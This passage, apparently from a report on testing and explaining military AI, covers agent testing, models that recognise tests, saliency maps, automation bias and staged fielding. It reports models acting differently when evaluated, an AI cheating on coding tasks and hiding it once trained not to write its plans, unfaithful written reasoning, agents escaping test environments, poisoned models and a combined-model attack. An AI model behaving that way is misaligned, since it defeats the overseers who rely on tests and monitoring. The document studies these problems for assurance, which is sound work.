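How much to retest also depends on the stakes and on what changed. The National Academies expect later versions of a model to need shorter tests in most cases. But for systems that could lead to lethal effects, they want an operational test, perhaps in a detailed simulation, before the forces field any substantive update. Someone has to decide which updates are substantive. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced a hypothetical AI programme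 through the planning documents for the Pentagon's main route for buying software. They found weak or missing guidance on when to retrain a model, how to trace its origins, and how to handle a gradual loss of performance. They studied documents rather than real programmes, but their finding suggests that two offices could treat the same update very differently.

Evidence can also fail to carry over between organisations that use the same model. If the US Air Force certifies a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines and the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers don't have to accept or even read the Air Force's evidence, according to Courtney. Some new testing is clearly necessary because ships' turbines differ from aircraft engines, but ignoring the earlier results altogether seems wasteful.

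Courtney proposes three levels of certification. Low-risk office tools would go through automated checks within 72 hours. Tools for intelligence analysis or maintenance would get a 15-day review that builds on another service's results. Targeting systems and autonomous weapons would need a full assurance case. He gives no cost estimates and expects the services to resist giving up their independent authority to certify.

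### Why agents are harder to test

The ranking model takes in an image and produces a score in one step. An agent takes many steps, and each one affects the next. If an agent needs 50 steps to finish a task and has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake that makes the task fail, it will finish correctly only about 61% of the time. The actual rate can be higher, because real agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, or lower, because an early misunderstanding can make later mistakes more likely.

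The number of possible paths grows even faster. An agent that chooses among five tools at each of ten steps has almost 10 million possible sequences, not counting the different inputs it could give each tool. When ordinary software has too many cases to test, testers sort them into groups that should behave alike and try one from each. Richard and colleagues give an example of how this can fail. An agent that assigns military units proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester could reasonably group both as "unit reassignments", test only the harmless one, and miss the one that leaves the attacking force exposed.

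In June 2026 the Department of Defense announced Agent Network, a project in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing. Richard and colleagues reviewed testing practices and identified eight assumptions that connect test results to behaviour in the field. They argue that agents weaken all of them.

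| What testers usually assume | How agents weaken it | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| They can group possible behaviours and sample each group | Agents put together new actions as they work | Confine the agent to a stated role and judge the whole path, not just the result |
| They know the inputs beforehand | Agents choose which sources to consult | Record where each input came from |
| The connected tools and systems are fixed | New tools and agents join after certification | Use software to check risky actions before they take effect |
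| Repeated trials come from a stable process | Small differences grow from step to step | Run the same task many times to learn the normal variation |
| Results stay valid until someone changes the system | Stored memories change an agent's behaviour | Compare it with a frozen copy |
| The objective stays the same | Agents change priorities as events unfold | Trace what caused each change |
| Parts work together as they did apart | Agents pass loosely worded messages to one another | Test the whole group, and again when its members change |
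| An operator can supervise | Agents may act too fast and too often | Left for future research |

Memory is the least familiar of these problems. Suppose an agent tracks the ships near a fleet and stores its own guesses along with the sightings. After a month, those guesses affect what it tells each new watch officer. Nobody has changed the software, so nothing prompts a new test, yet the agent no longer behaves as it did when testers approved it. Erasing its memory every night would restore the tested version but make the agent much less useful. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved agent and regularly giving it and the fielded agent a sample of the same live inputs. A growing difference between their answers would show how far the fielded agent has moved from the tested one, but not which of them is right.

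A group of agents can also fail even when each agent has passed its own tests. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker used two models that each complied with less than 3% of harmful requests when attacked alone. By combining them, the attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time. The experiment was a deliberate attack rather than a failure in a military planning system, but it is good evidence that testing each model separately isn't enough to show that the combined system is safe.

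Grading an agent's work is also difficult. Experts are slow, so developers increasingly use a second AI model as a judge. In one experiment, researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions unchanged, and the judges' false positive rate rose by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues, who cite this experiment, recommend using AI judges to explore and sort results rather than to certify a system.

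The most promising proposal is probably the check on risky actions, because it reduces what the trials have to prove. If separate software blocks every order to move a combat unit until an officer approves it, testers can verify that software with ordinary methods and don't need 30,000 clean runs to show that the agent never moves a unit without approval. This works only for dangers that somebody can write down as a rule, and "never leave the main attack exposed" is much harder to code than "ask before moving a unit". The check also relies on the officer's supervision, which is the only assumption for which Richard and colleagues offer no tests.

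The paper draws on public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and on about a dozen interviews with personal contacts. It includes no original tests of agents. Secret programmes may already have solved some of these problems. Many of the methods the paper proposes come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command. The paper therefore concludes only that testers can support narrow claims about an agent in a defined role, not a general claim that the agent is reliable.

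### Models that recognise a test

A test is a poor guide to later behaviour if the system can tell that it is being tested and acts differently as a result. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and reduce their emissions while it ran. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers helped to expose the deception in 2014 by measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

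Such behaviour can arise in a language model without anyone programming it. The model's training data includes a great deal about AI tests, and test questions often look artificial. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given a random example of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%. Both people and models recognised tests more easily in transcripts of agents doing tasks than in chats. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now several generations old, and newer models probably recognise tests at least as well.

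A model that recognises a test may answer as it would have anyway, but it may also behave better because it is being tested. This possibility reduces what a clean record can prove. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those. Of 29,956 clean trials, only about 3,000 then provide evidence about its behaviour in use, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If it recognises every test, none of the trials provide that evidence.

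In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, Pistillo and Stix (2025) know of no evaluation that can guarantee that a model tends to behave as intended, although evaluations can catch a model that does not. Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by using records of real tasks, with the same tools and untidy data that staff work with. They can also measure the system in ordinary use, as the Volkswagen researchers did. Tests are harder to hide from agents, which can look around their environment, as those that broke into Hugging Face did.

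All this matters much less for the commander's ranking model, because the image it scores is its only information about who is asking.

### The Air Force in 2023, and what came after

The Air Force has traditionally tested an aircraft in two phases. Developmental testing checks whether it is safe to fly and meets its specifications, and operational testing checks whether ordinary crews can carry out missions with it. In 2023, the National Academies found that this system had worked well for 70 years but did not suit software that developers keep retraining. The Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI, and the Pentagon's office for operational testing had issued no formal guidance on it. An official from that office told the Academies' committee that the department was "not where we need to be", and asked how much testing is enough.

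The committee also found that nobody below the Secretary of the Air Force and the service chiefs had the authority to make the necessary changes. It recommended appointing a senior official responsible for AI testing across the department. It pointed out that the Air Force had followed similar advice about experimentation some years earlier, with great success.

Some of what was missing in 2023 now exists, and people have proposed other tools to fill the remaining gaps.

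| Tool | What it would add | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Department-wide test manual | Common procedures for operational tests of AI | Took effect in December 2024 |
| Continuous benchmarking | The same tasks for every new model and version | Pilot project since 2024, wider programme proposed |
| AI sandboxes and test infrastructure | Places to run large or risky trials under control | Required by Congress and receiving investment |
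| Readiness scale for AI | Checks on data, users and oversight as well as performance | Proposed in 2025 |
| Three levels of certification | Faster approval for low-risk uses | Proposed in 2026 |

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, so it fills the gap the official described. According to Courtney, the manual requires the government to use test data that the contractor did not train on. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing, which comes earlier.

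Continuous benchmarking would help most with frequent updates, because testers could run an established set of military tasks on each new model as it arrived. Scale AI began a pilot project with the department in February 2024. The Federation of American Scientists proposes turning such efforts into a permanent programme, with a central store of results and with testing before the department awards a contract. It acknowledges that experts don't agree on how often to retest a model in service. The Federation also wants benchmarks for people and AI working together. It cites an experimental air combat programme in which test pilots often overruled the AI too early because its tactics looked strange to them. A benchmark of the AI alone would not have revealed this problem. CNAS similarly cautions that technical scores may not correspond directly to performance in operations.

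Congress has required the department to set up AI sandboxes, enclosed computing environments for experiments. The department has also invested in a Joint AI Test Infrastructure. Such environments would make it cheaper to run thousands of trials, and a properly sealed one could contain agents like those that escaped from their tests in 2026.

Browne and Bailey (2025) propose the readiness scale in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*. Armed forces already rate new technology from 1, when someone has observed the basic principles, to 9, when the system has worked successfully in operations. Browne and Bailey object that an AI system can reach level 7 by working in a realistic demonstration and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They would add five requirements: the system follows its commanders' intentions and rules, test evidence justifies confidence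 in it, someone oversees it throughout its life, its data suit the mission, and its users are trained. A system would have to meet a minimum standard on each, so excellent accuracy could not make up for untrained operators. On such a scale, Patriot would have scored badly in 2003 because of its crews' training, whatever its record against missiles.

Browne and Bailey suggest that a system might pass the first requirement if extensive testing shows that it never breaks certain rules. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of trials. Three hundred scenarios without a violation would rule out a violation rate of 1 in 100. That assurance may be enough for a scheduling tool, but hardly for a weapon that must not fire during a ceasefire.

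Someone must decide what failure rate is acceptable before the official can use the formula to work out how much testing is enough. Courtney reports that each American military service still sets its own standards for sample sizes and statistical methods, even for systems that carry similar risks. Congress has ordered a joint team to write a common framework for assessing AI models, due in June 2027.

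## What an explanation adds to a test result

A good test record shows the commander how many times her model succeeded in the conditions that testers tried. If she also knew why the model succeeded, she could judge whether it would succeed in other conditions. An explanation is an account of why a system produced a given output. Researchers call it faithful when it matches what the system computed.

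Developers, testers, commanders, troops and regulators need explanations for different reasons, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek's presentation from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The table lists four purposes, using the image-ranking model as an example.

| Purpose | A question about the model | What a test record offers |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour in untested conditions | Will it find launchers in snow? | Little, unless somebody tested it in snow |
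| Finding faults | Is it responding to tyre tracks? | A count of mistakes, without their causes |
| Judging one output | Should an analyst believe today's top image? | An average error rate, the same for every image |
| Answering for a decision | Why did the staff report a launcher at a farm? | Grounds for having relied on the model at all |

Predicting how a model will behave and finding its faults both require a faithful explanation. If the model responds to tyre tracks but its explanation mentions axles, the commander will wrongly expect it to work when snow covers the tracks. An analyst judging a single image mainly needs a reason she can check against it in the time she has.

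Investigators can often establish who is accountable for a decision without knowing much about how the model works. They need to know which version was running, what data it received, who approved the decision and what tests the approvers had seen, and ordinary records can supply this. But after a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado in 2003, investigators could also say how to narrow Patriot's classification rules, because people could read them. If a neural network had classified the aircraft, the investigators could have replayed the data and reproduced the mistake, but they would have had no rule to correct.

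### A detector that learned the ground

Browne and Bailey note that a vision model trained mostly on desert images may perform poorly in jungle. A worked example shows how such a model could pass its tests and how an explanation might reveal the weakness.

Suppose an army trains a detector on desert photographs. Vehicles have usually churned up the ground in the photographs that contain them, while the photographs without vehicles mostly show smooth sand. The detector learns only this difference, so it reports a vehicle whenever a photograph shows churned ground. Testers try it on 1,000 new desert photographs, half of them with vehicles. Churned ground appears in 475 of the 500 with vehicles and in 25 of the 500 without, so the detector is right 95% of the time.

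The army now moves to farmland and forest, where crews park on firm ground under the trees and farmers plough their fields. In the next 1,000 photographs, churned ground appears in only 50 of the 500 with vehicles and in 200 of the 500 without. The detector therefore misses 90% of the vehicles and raises a false alarm on 40% of the empty photographs. It is right 35% of the time, which is worse than chance.

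One common explanation method produces a saliency map, a copy of the picture that highlights the areas with the most influence on the output. If the highlights keep falling on the soil beside the vehicles, testers have a reason to suspect that the system is relying on the ground. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a similar problem in medicine, where a network for reading X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the images. The word identified the type of X-ray machine and had nothing to do with the medical content.

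A saliency map is only a clue, because it shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In Rudin's example, the maps of evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for a photograph of a dog. In the army's case, even highlights on the vehicles would not settle what the detector had learned, because it might be responding to their sand-coloured paint, which vehicles in a forest would not have.

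The testers can settle this with an experiment. They erase the vehicles from 100 photographs, leaving the ground unchanged, and paste vehicles onto grass in 100 others. If the detector still reports vehicles in most of the first set and misses most of those on grass, it relies on the ground. Testers who already suspected the ground could run this experiment without the map, but there are dozens of things to suspect, and the map lets them find the right one with 200 edited pictures instead of many thousands of trials. If the detector passes, they have ruled out only this shortcut.

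### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA ran a research program to make such explanations useful to troops and analysts. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) date the idea to 2015 and the research to 2017 to 2021, and say the goal was to help users understand, trust and manage AI systems. Gunning and Aha report in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that 11 teams built explainable systems, another studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. The teams worked on two kinds of problem. In one, a system picked out items from a mass of images and video, and an analyst decided which were worth reporting. In the other, an operator decided which missions to give an autonomous vehicle.

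Some teams changed deep networks so that the networks learned features people could name. Others built models with a readable structure from the start. A third approach was to vary the inputs to a finished black box and fit a simpler model to its behaviour. Charles River Analytics, which led one team, systematically added and removed concepts that mattered to users and measured the effect on the output, much as the testers did with their edited photographs.

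The evaluation plan called for testing each system with full, partial and no explanations, and comparing it with an ordinary system that could not explain itself. Testing the system with its explanations switched off was important because making a system explainable can change its accuracy. If the evaluators compared it only with the ordinary system, they could not tell whether a difference came from the explanations or from a better or worse model. They wanted to measure whether users liked the explanations, could predict the system's behaviour, did their task better, and trusted the system when they should.

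About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies, 10,800 of them without supervision, for example through an online marketplace for small jobs. Turek reports that users preferred systems with explanations, but that explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. The effort of interpreting them could also make people perform worse.

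Some of the clearest results concerned developers and testers. One technique checked whether a network was using the same kind of evidence for a decision as it had in training. When the task was to tell similar aircraft apart, the technique raised accuracy from 87.5% to 88.9%. Another tool helped people find "poisoned" models, in which an attacker has planted a hidden trigger that causes mistakes. A person using the tool did better than the automated detectors available in September 2020. This matters especially to armed forces, because ordinary test images would rarely contain the trigger.

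In a medical study, radiologists who saw examples chosen to explain an algorithm could predict its answer better than they could diagnose the patient's condition. Being able to predict the answer may help a doctor know when the algorithm will go wrong, but someone can predict a system's answer without knowing whether it is correct.

Turek's presentation gives no effect sizes for the user studies, and most of the participants were not analysts or soldiers. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, an account from within the programme, reports that explanations had to be closely tailored to each scenario, and that many agents that seemed to perform well were extremely brittle and did not lend themselves to explanation. The programme ended before chatbots were widely used, so it did not deal with systems that can produce a fluent explanation of anything on request.

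### Models that write out their reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a supervisor can read it without special tools. But the model generates this reasoning too, and it may not match the computation behind the answer. LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), a British article, warns that users often receive AI-generated explanations, which can hide faulty logic.

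In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One set of computations estimated the answer's rough size and another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of carrying the one. The answer was correct, but the model had not computed it that way. Tracing was more faithful to the computation than the model's explanation, but it was slow and gave the researchers a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

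Another Anthropic experiment that year measured how often written reasoning leaves out something important. The researchers added hints about the answer to test questions. When a model used the hint, its reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Both models are now old, and newer ones may have different rates.

Written reasoning can still expose faults. OpenAI found in 2025 that a second model could catch an AI cheating on programming tasks by reading its reasoning, because the AI often wrote down its plan to cheat. When OpenAI trained the AI not to write such plans, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. So operators have good reason to stop an agent that writes that it intends to leave its authorised network, but they learn much less from reasoning that looks innocent.

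Reading a model's written reasoning may also become a weaker safeguard from one model to the next. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. A force that adopts new models within 30 days of release would have to check each time whether reading the reasoning still catches misbehaviour, for example by giving the model tasks on which it is known to cheat.

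### What operators do with advice

Even a faithful explanation helps an operator only if it improves her decisions. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make people doubt it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Both can cause deaths, as when the Patriot crews of 2003 trusted a wrong classification. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly but the crew rejected the identification.

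*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports what is probably the largest experiment on the subject in a national security setting, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and was described either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing it.

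People who knew almost nothing about AI changed their answers after receiving its advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with a little more knowledge and experience, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That is plausible, but these rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them.

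Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers participants' practice scores and the AI's advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves.

| Measure | Cadets | Comparable public |
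|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated rate of doing so when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. This is an encouraging sign that officers may pay attention to test results.

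But training may not be the reason. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after controlling for practice scores, but they do not claim to have shown what caused it. The public also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and cadets in a classroom may behave differently from officers in a war.

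The last row of the table probably overstates algorithm aversion, which Kahn and colleagues use it to measure. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice. The paper counts 516, so the measure seems to include cadets who kept their answer because the AI agreed with them, which is not aversion.

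Nobody in either experiment saw an explanation. Research with civilians suggests that adding one can make automation bias worse. In 2021 Gagan Bansal, then at the University of Washington, and colleagues had people do tasks such as law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not improve results beyond what the AI's advice alone achieved, but they made people more likely to accept that advice, whether it was right or wrong.

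Researchers at Microsoft reported a similar problem the same year, after experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats. Some saw the formula a model used, and others saw only its estimate. A short, visible formula made it easier to predict the model's estimates. But people who could see the formula were worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

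These results seem to contradict DARPA's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. The difference may be whether the explanation makes the answer easier to check. If a map highlights bare soil, an analyst can see at a glance that something is wrong. If the model writes that it found "a long vehicle with four axles", she has to search the image for the axles, and late in a shift she may just believe it. Kahn and colleagues cite research in favour of having users verify outputs independently, and warn that explanations that are simplistic or demanding can encourage misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

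A good test record can also make operators careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more careless errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the commander's analysts see the model succeed 96 times in 100, they may stop looking for the four failures. She could counter this by having them judge a small sample of images before they see the model's ranking.

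### Whether to require an explanation

Rudin thinks explaining black boxes is the wrong remedy and would rather use models that are interpretable by design, which means that people can follow how they reach their answers. Explanations of a black box usually come from a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the black box, and if the two models agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong. Even a close imitation can give the wrong reasons. For example, a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record may look as if it uses race, because all three are correlated.

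Rudin denies that this usually reduces accuracy, at least when the data are meaningful measurements. American courts use a commercial system called COMPAS, with more than 130 inputs, to predict who will be arrested again. On data from one Florida county, a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms on the same data differed by at most 1%. Understanding the results well enough to correct the data brought larger gains. She also criticises a DARPA chart that showed accuracy falling as explainability rises, because it was not based on data. DARPA labelled the chart "notional".

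Opponents of requiring explanations often argue from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully know why lithium steadies mood. Explanations have also misled them. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, on the plausible theory that this would stop the disease returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. Opponents conclude that patients are safer with a treatment that has passed careful trials than with one that merely makes sense. If an opaque model diagnoses more accurately, they argue, insisting on a less accurate one would lead to more deaths. They would instead protect patients by allowing each model only in the tasks for which trials have proved its accuracy.

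The last part of that argument applies well to war, and so does the warning about plausible theories. The Mark 14 torpedo's designers could explain exactly how it should work, yet it often failed in combat. But medical trials are informative because next year's patients will mostly resemble this year's, and because tumours don't change their appearance to evade the scanner. Enemy crews may study the model and disguise themselves to evade it. When they change their camouflage, the old trials are little guide to how the model will perform, and knowing what it responds to becomes much more valuable.

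Trials may also be impossible for the decision that matters. A network that predicted deaths from pneumonia once rated patients with asthma as low-risk, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. Suppose an army has a similar model for attacks on convoys. Its predictions for past convoys are excellent, but it rates the most dangerous road as safe because every convoy on that road has had an armed escort. An officer who uses it to decide which convoys can go without an escort will get people killed. No acceptable trial would reveal the error beforehand, because the trial would mean sending unprotected convoys down the road. A readable model would at least give the officer a chance to notice the error.

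Rudin's argument is harder to apply in war, because an enemy who steals a model with readable rules can see immediately what to hide. She doubts that secrecy is needed to stop people from gaming a model, since a well-designed model measures something real. Improving a credit score, for instance, should mean becoming a better borrower. But a crew that hides a launcher's axles under a tarpaulin can fool a model without changing what the launcher is. Opacity is a weak defence, since attackers can also find a network's weaknesses by experiment, but readable rules would make those experiments unnecessary.

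Rudin's case for readable models is also strongest for tasks where an army needs them least, such as predicting which engine parts will fail. That task has meaningful measurements and thousands of repeated outcomes, so a readable model may be as accurate as an opaque one, but the opaque one can also be tested thoroughly. Deep networks have had a large advantage with images. Rudin accepts this, though she argues that designers can build some interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. Her work on this question also predates today's large language models, for which nobody has an equally capable readable substitute.

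How much explanation an organisation should demand also depends on whether a person can check the output directly. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation. The commander's analysts can open the top image and see whether it shows a launcher, so they can often work without an explanation. They could not directly check a forecast that an attack will come on Thursday.

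Rudin's stricter proposal would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A defence ministry could put that requirement in its contracts without waiting for the dispute to end. If the best interpretable model missed 5 launchers in 100 and the black box missed 4, the commander might well choose the interpretable model for a border where the enemy often changes methods. If the interpretable model missed 30 instead, she would have a strong reason to use the black box and focus on testing it in snow.

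## Weighing delay against failure

Testing the ranking model in snow would take the commander months, and her analysts would have to search by hand in the meantime. She can weigh this delay against the risk of failure with simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance of a serious failure if she fields the model now, and *q* the smaller chance if she first spends *m* months testing it and fixing what she finds. Let *L* be the loss from a failure, and *V* the value of each month of use.

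If she fields the model now, her expected cost is *pL*. If she tests first, it is *qL* + *mV*, because some risk remains and she gives up *m* months of use. Testing first is therefore better when:

(*p* − *q*)*L* > *mV*

The left side is the expected loss that testing prevents, and the right side is the loss from delay. Both need the same unit, which is hard to find when one is measured in soldiers' lives and the other in analysts' hours. *V* also has to include the launchers that the model would find but analysts searching by hand would miss.

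Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of failure is 5% if the system is fielded now (*p*) and 1% if it is tested first (*q*). Testing takes six months and each month of use is worth 2, so the delay loses 12. If the loss from a failure (*L*) is 400, the expected total loss is 20 for fielding now and 16 for testing first. If *L* is 200, the totals are 10 and 14. The two options have the same expected loss when *L* is 300.

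### Fielding in stages

Staged fielding means giving a system real work in steps, with limits that the organisation relaxes as evidence accumulates. Suppose that during the months of testing, limited use earns a share *s* of the model's full value and carries a share *e* of its risk. The expected cost is then:

*epL* + *qL* + (1 − *s*)*mV*

The first term is the risk during limited use, the second is the risk that remains afterwards, and the third is the value lost because of the limits. In the table, *s* is 0.4 and *e* is 0.1.

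| Loss from a failure | Field now | Test first | Field in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 14 | 10.2 |
| 400 | 20 | 16 | 13.2 |

Staging is clearly better when the loss is 400, and fielding now is slightly better when it is 200. With these numbers, staging is the best option for any loss between about 206 and 960. Below that range, more is lost through the limits than is protected by them. Above it, even a tenth of the original risk is too much to accept before testing ends.

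These results depend heavily on *e*. If the limits only halved the risk, staging would cost 21.2 when the loss is 400, which is more than either alternative. Having analysts read every image in the order the model ranks them probably keeps *e* low, because they still find a launcher at the bottom of the list, only later. For an agent that can break out of its test environment, as some did in 2026, *e* could be close to 1 regardless of the rules.

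The formula also assumes that limited use reveals nothing that testing would not, but some faults appear only in use. If a failure caused a loss of 200 and staging cut the remaining risk to 0.5% instead of 1%, the total expected loss from staging would be 9.2, which is lower than from fielding now.

### Four uses compared

The next table applies the same numbers to four uses and changes only the loss. The losses are invented too, but their order is realistic.

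| Use | Loss from a failure | Field now | Test first | Field in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | 20 | 1 | 12.2 | 7.5 |
| Intelligence summariser | 400 | 20 | 16 | 13.2 |
| Targeting aid | 2,000 | 100 | 32 | 37.2 |
| Nuclear warning | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 10,012 | 15,007 |

An AI assistant that drafts leave forms can go into use immediately if it has no access to sensitive data, because somebody can correct a bad form. An assistant that can read every unit's maintenance records could reveal the force's weak points, so it belongs further down the table.

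An intelligence summariser's mistakes can be reversed as long as analysts have the original reports and nobody has acted on the summary. This makes the summariser a good candidate for staged deployment. It could start by summarising reports that an analyst will read anyway, and be kept out of ministerial briefings until its record justifies using it there.

A targeting aid can cause deaths, which nobody can reverse. Testing first has the lowest loss in the table, and staging would beat it only if the limits removed more than 95% of the risk. War can change that by making each month of use more valuable. If a month were worth 20 instead of 2, the loss would be 100 for fielding now, 140 for testing first and 102 for staging, so fielding now would be slightly better than staging. But limits that removed 98% of the risk would reduce the loss from staging to 94, so even then the commander should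 look for better limits before she gives up on staging.

For nuclear warning, the table leaves out the best option, which is not to use the system. Even after testing, the expected loss is 10,000, while five years of use would be worth only 120. The chance of a disaster would have to fall below about 1 in 8,000 for the system to be worth using, and no test could show that for events that have never happened. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that had entered service about a year earlier reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. Sunlight reflected from clouds had set off the sensors. The human check worked, but Petrov had only minutes to decide and little to check the report against.

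These examples involve two kinds of reversibility: whether people can undo a mistake and whether they can withdraw the system. Someone could switch off a nuclear warning system in a second, but a single false alarm might already have started a war. An office assistant's mistakes are easy to undo, but a headquarters that has dismissed its clerks may find it very hard to give up the assistant.

### What the comparison leaves out

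For unexplained behaviour, nobody knows *p*. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The average is still 5%, so the expected loss from fielding the model now is unchanged, but the commander may be able to find out which figure is right before she decides. Suppose also that a failure means a loss of 400 and the model's service life is worth 15. If she fields it without a trial, she can expect to gain 15 and lose 20, a net loss of 5. If a trial reveals the true risk, she can field the model at 1%, for an expected net gain of 11, and reject it at 9%, for a gain of zero. The average gain is 5.5, so the trial is worth running if the loss from running it is smaller than that.

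*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) proves a similar result about uncertainty over how good AI will become. If the range of possible outcomes widens but the average stays the same, the value of full deployment does not change, while waiting and piloting become more valuable because the organisation can still decline to deploy. Not knowing *p* is therefore a reason to run tests and small trials, provided they can distinguish good systems from bad ones. If they can't, it is a reason for tighter limits but not for a longer wait.

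Irreversibility also favours caution. A model by the economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that harm shows up only when people use the technology. In an example with two periods of use, the technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if it turns out to be harmful, damage of 4 in each. If a government can withdraw the technology after a bad first period, full adoption is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below 40%. Without the chance to learn, the limit would be 25%. If the government can't withdraw it, full adoption is best only when the chance of harm is below about 14%. Above that, partial adoption is best, or none if the chance of harm is high enough.

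Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman are more cautious in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, concluding that it is best to adopt the technology gradually as society learns about the risks. Gans attributes the difference to their assumption that the harm becomes known over time whether or not anyone uses the technology. Economic Policy's summary of his argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, concludes that a pause makes sense mainly if people learn something during it. Waiting would teach the commander about snow but not about how an enemy would respond to the model.

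If what users learn early makes later months more valuable, the loss from delay is greater than *mV*. Suppose a six-month head start makes each of the following 24 months worth 0.25 more. The loss from delay then rises from 12 to 18, and a failure must do 450 in harm, rather than 300, before it is better to test first than to field now. Staging loses less because its users are already learning.

However, fast progress in AI does not always favour early fielding. Tewari points out that an installed system may gain only part of the benefit of later improvements. If next year's models are 50% better, but a headquarters gets only a fifth of that gain because its procedures are built tightly around today's model, its system improves by only 10%. A headquarters that waited, or ran a pilot, could install the better model from the start. Designing the system so that staff can easily replace the model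 reduces this disadvantage. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, wrote about companies and left competition out of his model, although competition is the main reason armed forces give for hurrying.

A rival's behaviour can strengthen the case for either fielding a system early or testing it longer. If the rival pulls ahead during the months of testing, delay does more harm. But if early fielding prompts the rival to rush its own untested systems into service, as in the race model, both sides face more danger, especially where nuclear forces are involved.

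### How staged fielding works

Staged fielding borrows much of its method from commercial software, where engineers often release a new version to a few users before releasing it to everyone. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes a similar sequence for AI components. After checks in an enclosed environment, the new version runs in shadow, receiving the same live inputs as the old one but controlling nothing. It can take over real work only after this stage, and its approval remains provisional.

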